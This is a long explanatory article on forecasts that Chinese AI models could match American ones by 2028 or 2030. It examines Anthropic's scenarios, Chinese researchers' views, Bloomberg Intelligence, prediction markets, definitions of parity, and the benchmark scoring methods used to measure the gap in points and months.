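# Forecasts that China could match the United States in AI by 2028: how they are made and how reliable they have been

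## What is forecast for 2028, and who forecasts it

Analysts, AI companies and officials in both China and the United States forecast whether and when the best Chinese AI models will match the best American ones. Many of these forecasts focus on 2028 or 2030. Governments care whether China catches up because AI models now have military and intelligence uses, such as finding exploitable flaws in other countries' software, as well as commercial ones.

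Most of these forecasts concern the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given date. These are large general-purpose systems that write text and computer code, reason through problems and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI build such models. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai (GLM), and Alibaba (Qwen), while Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu also train large models. Rankings change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but had fallen to ninth two months later, behind newer American models, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), a September Associated Press report published by ABC News.

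### Terms that every forecast uses

Compute is the processing power of the chips that developers use to train AI models and run them for users. Forecasters treat it as the main input because more compute has generally meant better models.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score models. The score gap is the difference between the best American and the best Chinese result. The lag is that gap expressed in time, usually in months.

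An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Chinese laboratories have released many of their strongest models this way, while American companies mostly keep theirs closed. Alibaba's Qwen family had passed a billion downloads by January 2026, according to *Why China’s Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*.

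Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can give a developer that is behind the same abilities at a fraction of what they cost the leader. The US government accuses Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale.

Export controls are the US and allied rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American firms design the most capable chips, so the rules directly affect how much compute Chinese laboratories can get. Governments can tighten or loosen them at short notice, so any forecast for 2028 depends partly on predicting policy.

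### Anthropic's two scenarios

The source that deals most directly with 2028 is a policy paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, describes two scenarios for that year and gives no probability for either.

In the first scenario, American models are "12-24 months ahead on intelligence, and the lead is growing". An American laboratory releases a model in 2028 with a large jump in ability, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. This outcome depends on policymakers stopping the smuggling of chips, closing off Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and its servicing, and acting against distillation. Even if the United States and its allies do these things, it only "may be possible to lock in" such a lead.

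In the second scenario, policymakers do nothing more or relax the rules. The paper's introduction describes Chinese firms "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America". Its detailed description is milder, with Chinese models slightly less capable, "only a few months behind US models", and approaching parity. China's advantage in this version is that its companies, army and government adopt near-frontier models faster than their American counterparts, and Chinese suppliers win foreign customers on price.

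The difference matters to anyone who cites the paper as a forecast of parity. Anthropic estimated the American lead in May 2026 as "at least several months", though it cautioned that such estimates are uncertain. If China's AI ecosystem were a few months behind in 2028, the gap would therefore be close to what it is now. The first scenario, in which the gap grows to a year or two, would be a larger change.

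Anthropic attributes that growth to compute, which lets laboratories run more experiments and so find better algorithms. As AI models take over more of the research, the side with more compute also has better models to do it, so its advantage compounds. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have nonetheless stayed close because they have found two ways round their shortage of compute. The first is to use American chips, either smuggled into China or rented abroad. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, and at the time of the paper US export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The second is distillation, which uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. Anthropic expects the underlying difference in compute to show if both routes are closed.

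The credibility of this forecast depends on how much of China's progress came through those two routes. Anthropic itself credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent. If that talent, and the efficient methods it developed under scarcity, explain most of why the gap is narrow, stricter enforcement would produce a smaller lead than 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic also has a stake in the answer. It competes with the Chinese laboratories, counts itself among the targets of distillation, and has a chief executive who has publicly supported export controls. Both scenarios support the policies that the paper recommends. Chip sellers have the opposite commercial interest, because if people believe China will catch up regardless, the controls seem only to reduce sales. Either interest is a reason to check a claim, though it does not refute it. The main things to check here are the size of the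 compute gap and how much of China's progress is due to distillation.

### Two answers from Chinese laboratories

On 10 January 2026, several of China's leading AI researchers met in Beijing at AGI-Next, a summit hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* records that the panel was asked whether the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Two of the answers were widely repeated.

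Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was the optimist. He said that a Chinese company could become the world's leading AI firm within that period, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions*. He argued that once someone has shown that a technique works, Chinese teams reproduce it quickly and then improve on it, as they did in electric vehicles. He attached conditions, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* gives in translation. China would have to solve its shortage of chip production capacity, above all in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. It would also need business customers more willing to pay for software and more people prepared to bet on unproven ideas. Yao thought the lack of such people might be the core of the problem. He named OpenAI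 as the company most likely to lead if a new approach to AI emerged by 2027.

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that any Chinese company would surpass companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI in three to five years at "less than 20%", and called even that "highly optimistic". OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US* excerpts the South China Morning Post report that quotes him. He gave compute as the reason, saying that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much and spent a great deal of it on next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve existing customers. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributes the figure to researchers from several companies, including Tencent, which is hard to reconcile with what Yao said.

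The two men disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Yao's "could" is compatible with Lin's probability of just under a fifth, and Yao's conditions include the same shortage on which Lin based his doubts. Both were talking about a Chinese company taking the lead, which is harder than reaching parity, so the chance that Chinese models will draw level could be higher than Lin's figure. Neither man was talking about 2028 in particular, since a period of three to five years from January 2026 ends between early 2029 and early 2031.

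A third speaker, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist Tang Jie, said that the gap "might still be widening", because Chinese developers publish their best models while American companies hold many of theirs back. Comparisons of released models leave out laboratories' internal models, which can be well ahead of the public ones.

The speakers had mixed incentives. Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, which gave Tang a reason to tell investors that the company was catching up. He said the reverse, which lends his remark some weight. Complaints about scarce compute, however, can help a laboratory that wants more chips or more state support. Anthropic cites similar complaints by Chinese executives as evidence that export controls work. Lin and Anthropic therefore agree that compute holds China back, but the claim is useful to both. Their agreement is some evidence, though an independent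 count of chips would be stronger. Washington had meanwhile approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's advanced processors, and eWeek adds that Beijing reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases in favour of domestic chips.

### Forecasts that look to 2030

The Chinese government's own target is 2030, the year by which a State Council plan of July 2017 aims to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future concluded in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025) that China was "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States on that timetable. It compared the two countries on funding, regulation, talent, the spread of AI through the economy, model performance and compute, and found that in each area China either trailed or had no clear lead.

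The word "sustainably" is an important qualifier in that judgement, because the same analysts expected a very close contest, with China a near second and its models possibly ahead at times or in some sectors. A Chinese model at the top of a ranking for a few weeks in 2028 would not contradict them. They allowed that new algorithms or systems of cooperating AI agents could swing the contest either way before 2030. They also assumed, in a footnote, that the United States would keep up its current pace and advantages. That is a large assumption over five years, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns against this kind of focus on the sources of American leadership today. Recorded Future's headline judgement, if anything, plays down the Chinese challenge, although a company that sells threat intelligence might be expected to play it up.

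The most recent major forecast comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial-data company Bloomberg. On 28 October 2026, a team led by the analyst Francis Chan predicted that China would lead in eight of 17 key industries, including large language models, by the end of 2030. The fullest account is an article from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), *彭博行业研究：中国AI大模型将在2030年引领全球* (2026), whose title translates as "Bloomberg Intelligence: Chinese large AI models will lead the world in 2030". The forecast it describes is more modest than the title, since the analysts expect the two countries to lead AI development jointly, with neither likely to dominate in every area. American models may keep a slim lead at the frontier, while China has an advantage in low-cost applications because of its skill at optimising software. The analysts expect Chinese firms, which now mostly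 trail in chips and optical networking parts, to be competitive in both by 2030, but they do not expect China to be self-sufficient in semiconductors.

Together, these statements amount to a forecast of rough parity in 2030. China can be "leading" in language models while American models stay slightly ahead at the frontier only if "leading" includes cost and use as well as peak ability.

News reports dropped much of this as the forecast spread. A second Phoenix article, 凤凰网's *美媒最新研究报告称2030年中国将在8大关键产业领先全球* (2026), describes Chinese language models as surging to first place in the world, then repeats the caveat about the frontier a few lines later. Its writers add their own comment that a blockade can hold back markets but not capability. In Ukraine, InternetUA's *Китай може обійти США в розвитку штучного інтелекту до 2030 року* (2026) says in its title that China may overtake the United States.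 It also counts semiconductors among the industries in which China would gain the advantage, whereas Phoenix lists them only as competitive. 上游新闻's *中国在多个关键行业有望全球领先* (2026) brought the forecast to readers in Chongqing three days after publication. It took the forecast from the newspaper Reference News, which had taken it from Bloomberg's news service.

Bloomberg Intelligence writes for investors, so it focuses on which industries will be competitive and profitable. The second Phoenix article reports its view that Chinese AI companies will not make money until their price war eases, and that changes to Hong Kong's technology index could give shareholders more exposure to AI and robotics. In the forecast, it addresses the narrower question of whether the best Chinese model equals the best American one at a given time only by remarking on a slim American lead.

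### Undated claims and extended trend lines

No forecaster of comparable standing appears to have predicted unconditionally that China will match the United States in AI by 2028. The claim circulates mostly as a conditional scenario, such as Anthropic's, repeated without its conditions, or as an extrapolation of a recent trend.

Bloomberg Intelligence tracks the gap between American and Chinese models' scores each month. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that the gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. The analysts called this a trend, not a fluke. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". But in April, Caixin's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report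 Finds* (2026) had already reported a gap of 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index. These figures evidently come from different measures, so combining them into one trend would be misleading. Extrapolating from a single series can also mislead. If the gap had kept falling by three points a month, as it did from May to June, it would have reached zero in August 2026, but American models were still ahead in October.

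State media have an ongoing reason to report such figures enthusiastically. The State Council's 2017 plan, as Recorded Future summarises it, calls for publicising China's progress in AI to build public support for it. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials and state media call export controls futile to influence American policy, though Anthropic is itself a party to that argument. The figure in China Daily may still be right, but readers need to know who measured it and on what.

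Other predictions have no date, or concern something other than the frontier:

- Li Cheng, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, argued in June 2026 that China's strengths in energy and industrial applications could wear away the American lead. The report by Chow (2026), in *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid ‘structural challenges’*, describes these as long-term challenges.
- Rory Green, chief China economist at the investment research firm TS Lombard, said that most of the world's population could be running on Chinese technology in five to ten years, according to OODA Loop's *China’s AI surge*. That is a forecast about adoption, which cheap models can win without being the best.
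- State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* contains the prediction that a Chinese laboratory will overtake its American rivals on a major public ranking. One strong release at a quiet moment could make it come true.
- An American think tank held in 2024 that it was "only a matter of time" before China matched or surpassed the United States, in the words of ITIF's *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024). Without a date, no outcome in 2028 could show this to be wrong.

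One forecast is specifically for 2028, but it concerns computing performance, which is an input to AI. Metaculus, a forecasting site that pools volunteers' estimates, listed it in late 2025 beside a question by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023). Sixty forecasters expected the United States to have 64.5 per cent of the world's AI computing performance on 1 January 2028, with a range from about 54 to 78 per cent.

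### Why 2028

Forecasts focus on 2028 largely because of expectations about AI itself. Anthropic chose the year as the time "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived", meaning AI with the collective ability of a "country of geniuses in a data center". If such systems then do much of the work of building their successors, whoever is ahead may extend their lead, and a six-month lag would matter more than it does now. The date is also close enough to be useful for lobbying, and Anthropic addresses its paper to policymakers whose decisions in 2026 could still change the result.

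Both reasons depend on when human-level AI arrives. In 2025, Recorded Future cited estimates that put it between 2030 and 2035. If those estimates are right, 2028 has no special importance, and whether China has matched the United States by then decides little.

Chinese hardware plans also point to a later date. China has a working prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which is needed to make the most advanced chips. The prototype had produced no functioning chips when Digital Watch described it, and people familiar with the project did not expect commercial production until around 2030. Yao's first condition is therefore unlikely to be met by 2028. A forecast of parity for that year has to assume that Chinese laboratories will catch up by using foreign chips, using less advanced domestic ones, or making better use of the compute they have.

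## Turning "parity" into a question that can be settled

Commentators announced parity or near parity at least twice in 2026. In April Caixin described a score gap of 2.7 per cent as "near parity". In July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Kimi K3 then ranked third on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company. By early December the best Chinese model ranked twelfth on that index, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 钛媒体.

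Nobody can say whether Fedasiuk was wrong, because "caught up" has no fixed meaning. To make a forecast of parity testable, a forecaster has to specify the measure, how close the two countries must be on it, the time, and which models and companies count.

### What to compare

Most people who speak of parity are comparing the best Chinese model with the best American one, but the result depends on which American model and which test are used. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reviewed the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, so by a simple count it had passed OpenAI's model but not Anthropic's best. SPAR (2026), a research programme, found that the measured gap between the two countries varies nearly fivefold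 with the metric. A usable question therefore names one ranking and compares the top Chinese model on it with the top American one.

A forecaster could instead compare the best open-weight models, the typical model in use, national compute, or the use of AI across the economy. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) prefers to compare the depth of the field, since the United States has three leading laboratories and China has dozens that take turns leading. A forecaster could measure depth by counting the laboratories whose models come within a set distance of the top score. These measures can move in opposite directions, so a forecast about one is weak evidence about another.

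### Released models and hidden ones

RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) points out that the July rankings left out Mythos, which Anthropic had not publicly released. Leaving out unreleased models can make the lag look several months shorter. In a forum exchange, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the lag at under two months, because Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Another replied that the true lag was about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February.

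Laboratories rarely disclose what internal models they have, so a question about those models is hard to settle on its due date. Forecasters can restrict the question to released models, though this favours whichever country releases models faster. Or they can date each model from when its developer first had it working, and wait for that date to become public.

### How close counts as level

The strictest margin is zero. Under Kalshi's *TOPAI*, the terms of a contract on a US prediction market, the contract pays out only if a company's model ranks first outright on Arena. Arena's users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site converts the votes into Elo scores like those in chess. Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* also excludes ties. But Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*, which uses the same ranking, accepts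 a tie for first, a difference that traders could easily miss if they read only the titles.

Under a looser margin, models count as level when the difference between them is within measurement error. In the week to 2 August 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the Arena rankings, listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1509 points, give or take 6, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max fifth with 1496. A 13-point difference on the Elo scale means that voters prefer the leader about 52 per cent of the time, which few users would notice. According to MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), the differences between first and tenth place are often statistically insignificant.

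This margin favours models that testers have measured less precisely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data from around the end of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had almost the same score, about 145, but the confidence interval ran from 140 to 153 for Qwen3-Max and from 143 to 147 for Kimi. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval that began at 151.5. If overlapping intervals count as parity, Qwen3-Max had reached parity with Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi had not, only because the estimate for Qwen3-Max was less certain.

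A margin measured in time, such as a lag of no more than three months, avoids this problem if the same organisation estimates the lag in the same way throughout. It is also easier to use in a decision, because a government can work out how a three-month delay would affect it.

### A day at the top or a lasting position

Kalshi's contract pays out if the model is first on any day before the deadline. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) uses a single reading of the ranking, on 13 November 2026, with rules for breaking ties. The "any day" version can never be less likely than a single-day version with the same deadline. Prices in mid-2026 were consistent with this. Kalshi traders gave a Chinese model a 12 per cent chance of being first at some point before 2027, in the question that Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this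 year?* reproduces. Polymarket traders gave a Chinese model an 8 per cent chance of being first at the end of the year. The two prices are about a month apart, so the comparison is rough.

Positions change fast enough for the difference to matter. In the week of 16 to 22 November, IT之家 listed the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, in 22nd place, 39 points behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Kimi K3's score had risen from 1485 to 1488 since August, but American companies had released better models.

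One forecaster has already switched between the two standards. Before grading its prediction of a Chinese lead on "a major leaderboard", State of AI explained that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". The result had to cover broad ability and survive routine updates to the ranking. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) then graded the prediction a hit because Kimi K3 had come first on Arena's web development ranking in July, though it conceded that this was not an overall or sustained lead. By the week ending 2 August, Claude Opus 5 was first on that ranking. The grade fits the prediction's original wording but not State of AI's stricter explanation.

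### Who counts as Chinese

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by…* (2024) has the best definition of a Chinese organisation among the forecasting sites. An organisation counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters in mainland China, does most of its language-model work there, or has mainland owners who control it or hold at least half of it. Most data sets use a simpler rule. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) goes by the headquarters of the organisation that releases the model, and calls this an imperfect proxy. A company that moved its head office to Singapore but kept its researchers in Beijing would be Chinese under RAND's definition but foreign under *The ATOM Report*'s.

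Under either definition, a model counts as Chinese if a company headquartered in Beijing trains it on chips rented abroad. This makes sense for comparing models, because the company controls the model wherever the chips are. To compare national compute, a forecaster has to choose whether chips count toward the country where they are located, their owner's country or the country of the company renting them, and apply that choice to both sides.

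### "By 2028", and "if"

"By 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Counting from December 2026, the first reading leaves about 13 months and the second about 25. Positions could change a lot in the extra year, in either direction, since Chinese models slipped from fifth place to 22nd in less than four months. The Kalshi question avoids this ambiguity with the wording "before Jan 1, 2027". "Reach" is also ambiguous, because a country could reach parity in March 2027 and lose it by December 2028.

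A forecast also can't be scored if it depends on a condition that is never met. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 depend on what American policymakers do. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the American advantage in compute will be decisive "if leveraged strategically", and that export controls may have more effect later if current trends in training continue. If Washington closes half of the loopholes that Anthropic lists, a lag of eight months in 2028 would neither support nor refute either of Anthropic's scenarios.

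Forecasters can fix this by defining the condition as strictly as the outcome and giving probabilities for both. For example, a forecaster might see a 40 per cent chance of strict controls, a 5 per cent chance of parity with them and a 30 per cent chance without them. The overall chance of parity is then 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30, or 20 per cent, and anyone can score that figure whether or not Washington imposes strict controls.

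### One sentence, five forecasts

"China will reach AI parity by 2028" can mean any of the forecasts below. Each has a deadline of 31 December 2028 and assigns companies to countries by their headquarters. Forecasts about models count only released models.

| Precise version | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| The best Chinese open-weight model scores at least as high as the best American one on the Artificial Analysis index. | Already holds |
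| A Chinese model is alone in first place on an Arena ranking for a single type of task, on any day. | Happened in July 2026 |
| A Chinese model is within measurement error of first place on Arena's overall text ranking, on any day. | Close in August, further off since |
| The best Chinese model trails the best American one by no more than three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for six months in a row. | Some way off |
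| Organisations in China own as much AI compute as organisations in the United States. | Far off |

The open-weight version came true about four years before its deadline. Lambert and Brand followed some 1,500 open models and found that China's DeepSeek V3 passed the best American one on Arena in December 2024. China took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index at about the same time, and still led on both in January 2026. In July, Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026) found no Western open model as capable as Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

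Use of Chinese models rose some time after their performance did. Cumulative downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Chinese models were also the base for 70 per cent of new adapted versions in February. Lambert and Brand warn that automated systems inflate download counts, especially for small models, and that a company can download a model once and then run it many times. They also find that two large American open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, are unusually popular for their size.

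China leads in open-weight models partly because American companies keep their best models closed. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. China's lead in open-weight models is therefore not proof of parity at the frontier.

Qwen3.8-Max trailed by 13 points on the overall Arena ranking in August, which may have been within the combined error of the two scores. The deficit in November was 39 points, well outside that error. A single strong release could still close the gap, so this version is the most uncertain of the five.

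The version with a three-month lag is more demanding. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and never by less than four. The latest Artificial Analysis index also shows a Chinese model behind, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. That is a gap of 28 per cent, whereas China Daily reported one of 3 per cent in October. Artificial Analysis changed its tests at the end of that month, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old ones. A two-year question therefore needs a rule for what happens when its index changes.

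Parity in compute is the most distant. RAND put the American share of capacity at 77 per cent in 2025 and the Chinese share at 12 per cent. It describes the American advantage as roughly tenfold, although those shares imply a little over sixfold. Metaculus forecasters estimate that the American share will fall to 64.5 per cent by the start of 2028. If they are right, China would still be behind even if it held all of the remaining 35.5 per cent.

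### Whether the best model is the right target

RAND's commentary expected China to match American models that same year, but it argues that comparing the best models misses what matters. It compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, and a country with little compute can still train one excellent model, because a single training run uses only a fraction of the national total. But that country lacks the capacity to run the model for millions of users, try many research ideas at once and support several leading companies. If AI systems work as "virtual employees", a country with several times the compute can employ several times as many.

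Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also rejects the idea of a single race, but sees China's position more favourably. He argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* and in his testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), that Chinese policymakers are less interested in human-level AI than in efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, reported building more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan thinks American companies have some of the best robotics models but may struggle to manufacture on the same scale. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, adds that data from factories and robots may improve Chinese models in ways that are hard to copy.

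RAND and Chan both treat deployment as the goal, but RAND expects it to favour the United States and Chan sees China gaining from it. RAND assumes that the number of chips a country has limits deployment. Chan puts more weight on price and openness, since users inside or outside China can run a free model on hardware they already own. Neither has a decisive measurement yet. Recorded Future also thinks the spread of AI through the economy will very likely decide who benefits most. It found that patents favoured China in many industries, but could not tell which country was ahead. Forecasters cannot settle whether the two countries have reached "parity in use" until they agree on how to measure it.

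For some purposes, though, the best model decides the outcome. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), which judges the contest on seven dimensions, describes how Mythos found software flaws that the best human experts and earlier AI systems had missed. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has not found, so a thousand copies of a weaker model may not substitute for one copy of a stronger one. The same can be true in science, where a discovery has to be made only once. More attempts sometimes make up for less ability, and RAND lists drug discovery as a field where a larger AI workforce helps. But Chan, too, told Congress that the United States must keep a lead in frontier model performance. In cyber operations, even a lead of a few months gives one side time to repair its own systems before the other can find the same flaws.

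## Measuring the gap between models in points and in months

Forecasters need both the score gap and the lag in months, because researchers measure scores but a forecast for 2028 is about time. Each test has its own scale, however, so a 6 per cent gap on an easy test can represent the same difference in ability as a 21 per cent gap on a hard one.

### Preference rankings

To turn its users' votes into a ranking, Arena looks for the set of scores that best accounts for all the votes together, using the formula behind Elo ratings in chess:

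P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

P is the probability that a voter prefers the higher-scoring model, and d is its lead in points. With no lead, P is 50 per cent. With a lead of 400 points, the odds are ten to one, so P is about 91 per cent.

The 2.7 per cent gap that commentators called "near parity" in April comes from this scale. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 per cent of the Chinese model's score. Under the formula, it means voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons.

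The win rate is more useful than a percentage of an Elo score, which has no fixed meaning. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so Arena could subtract 1,000 points from every model without changing any predicted win rate. The same two models would then have 503 and 464 points, a gap of 8.4 per cent.

Votes measure users' preferences, which only partly reflect what a model can do. For example, few voters can check a difficult proof. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can raise their scores by testing several variants of a model and by training on data from Arena-style conversations. Arena runs separate rankings for text, search, web development and agents, and the rules of these rankings can change. In October 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site changed how it calculates one component of the agent ranking, so agent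 scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

### Weighted averages

Other organisations give every model the same set of tests and average the results:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a model's score on one test, and each w is that test's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The Artificial Analysis index is calculated this way, as is the overall score of LiveBench, a public set of questions, puzzles and tasks.

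The choice of weights can change the gap substantially. Suppose one model scores 92 in mathematics and 70 on long tasks, and another scores 90 and 50. With equal weights, the averages are 81 and 70, a gap of 14 per cent. If mathematics counts for 80 per cent of the index, the averages are 87.6 and 82, a gap of 6 per cent. Neither weighting is wrong, but when an organisation changes its weights or tests, as Artificial Analysis did in October, it starts a new series of scores.

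Bloomberg Intelligence bases its percentages on LiveBench scores. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, scored 81.1 against 83.4 for the best model, from Anthropic. This 2.3-point difference is the "3 per cent" gap in the headlines. The percentage is meaningful because LiveBench, unlike an Elo score, has a real zero. But the gap is larger when measured by points lost. The American model lost 16.6 points out of 100 and the Chinese model lost 18.9, which is 14 per cent more. For someone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised, the failure rate may be the better comparison.

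### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A weighted average works only if every model has taken every test. In practice developers and researchers run different tests on different models, and they drop old tests once most models get nearly everything right. Examiners in schools have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different papers. Item response theory (IRT) is their solution, and its simplest form is

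p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a test taker answers a question correctly, θ is the test taker's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. p is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty and 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher. Elo's formula uses the same curve in different units, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty.

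Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses their method for its Capabilities Index (ECI). Their equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The new term, α, is a slope that differs from one benchmark to the next. It is high when all the tasks on a benchmark are about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them can then do nearly all of them. For example, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on the researchers' original scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0, they would score 40 and 66 per cent with a slope of 1, and 23 and 88 per cent with a slope of 3.

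The researchers left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, which left 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark as the zero point, while Epoch AI's published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As on Arena, a gap in ECI points is meaningful, but a percentage of an ECI score is not.

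To make the points more concrete, Ho and colleagues compared models' capability with the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The two were closely related. If this still holds for newer models, a model that leads by five ECI points can handle tasks a little more than twice as long.

The method also treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying where photographs were taken, while Google's models did better than predicted on the photograph benchmark. A country's lag in one field can therefore differ from its lag on the ECI.

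The S-shaped curve also shows why percentage gaps tend to shrink as models improve. If two models' abilities stay half a unit apart on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the follower scores about 48 per cent when the leader scores 60, which is 21 per cent lower. When the leader scores 90, the follower scores about 85, which is only 6 per cent lower, even though the gap in ability is unchanged. This could explain part of the fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's series. Ruling it out would require the scores behind the earlier percentages as well as those for September.

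### From a score to a lag

To express a gap in months, an analyst looks for the date when the leading country reached the follower's current score. The simplest way is to find the leading country's earlier top models that scored just below and just above it.

In Epoch AI's table from the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December, has a score of 144.6. That falls between the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, announced on 25 March (144.0), and OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April (146.8). The American frontier therefore passed DeepSeek's level between those two dates, seven and a half to eight months before DeepSeek-V3.2 was released.

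Interpolation narrows this to one date. DeepSeek's score lies about a fifth of the way from Gemini's to o3's. The corresponding date, a fifth of the way from 25 March to 16 April, is around 30 March, which gives a lag of eight months.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scored 145.3. That falls between the same two American models, and interpolation gives a matching date of 4 April, so its lag was a little under four months. The other Chinese model is almost equally capable, but its lag is twice as long because it came out four months later. A country's lag on a given day depends on the best model it has that day, so the lag grows by a day every day until a better model appears.

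The choice of method matters more when the American models on either side are far apart. DeepSeek-R1, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025, falls between OpenAI's weaker o1-mini, from September 2024, and its stronger o1, from that December. Matching R1 to o1-mini gives a lag of just over four months, matching it to o1 gives one month, and interpolating between the two gives a little under three.

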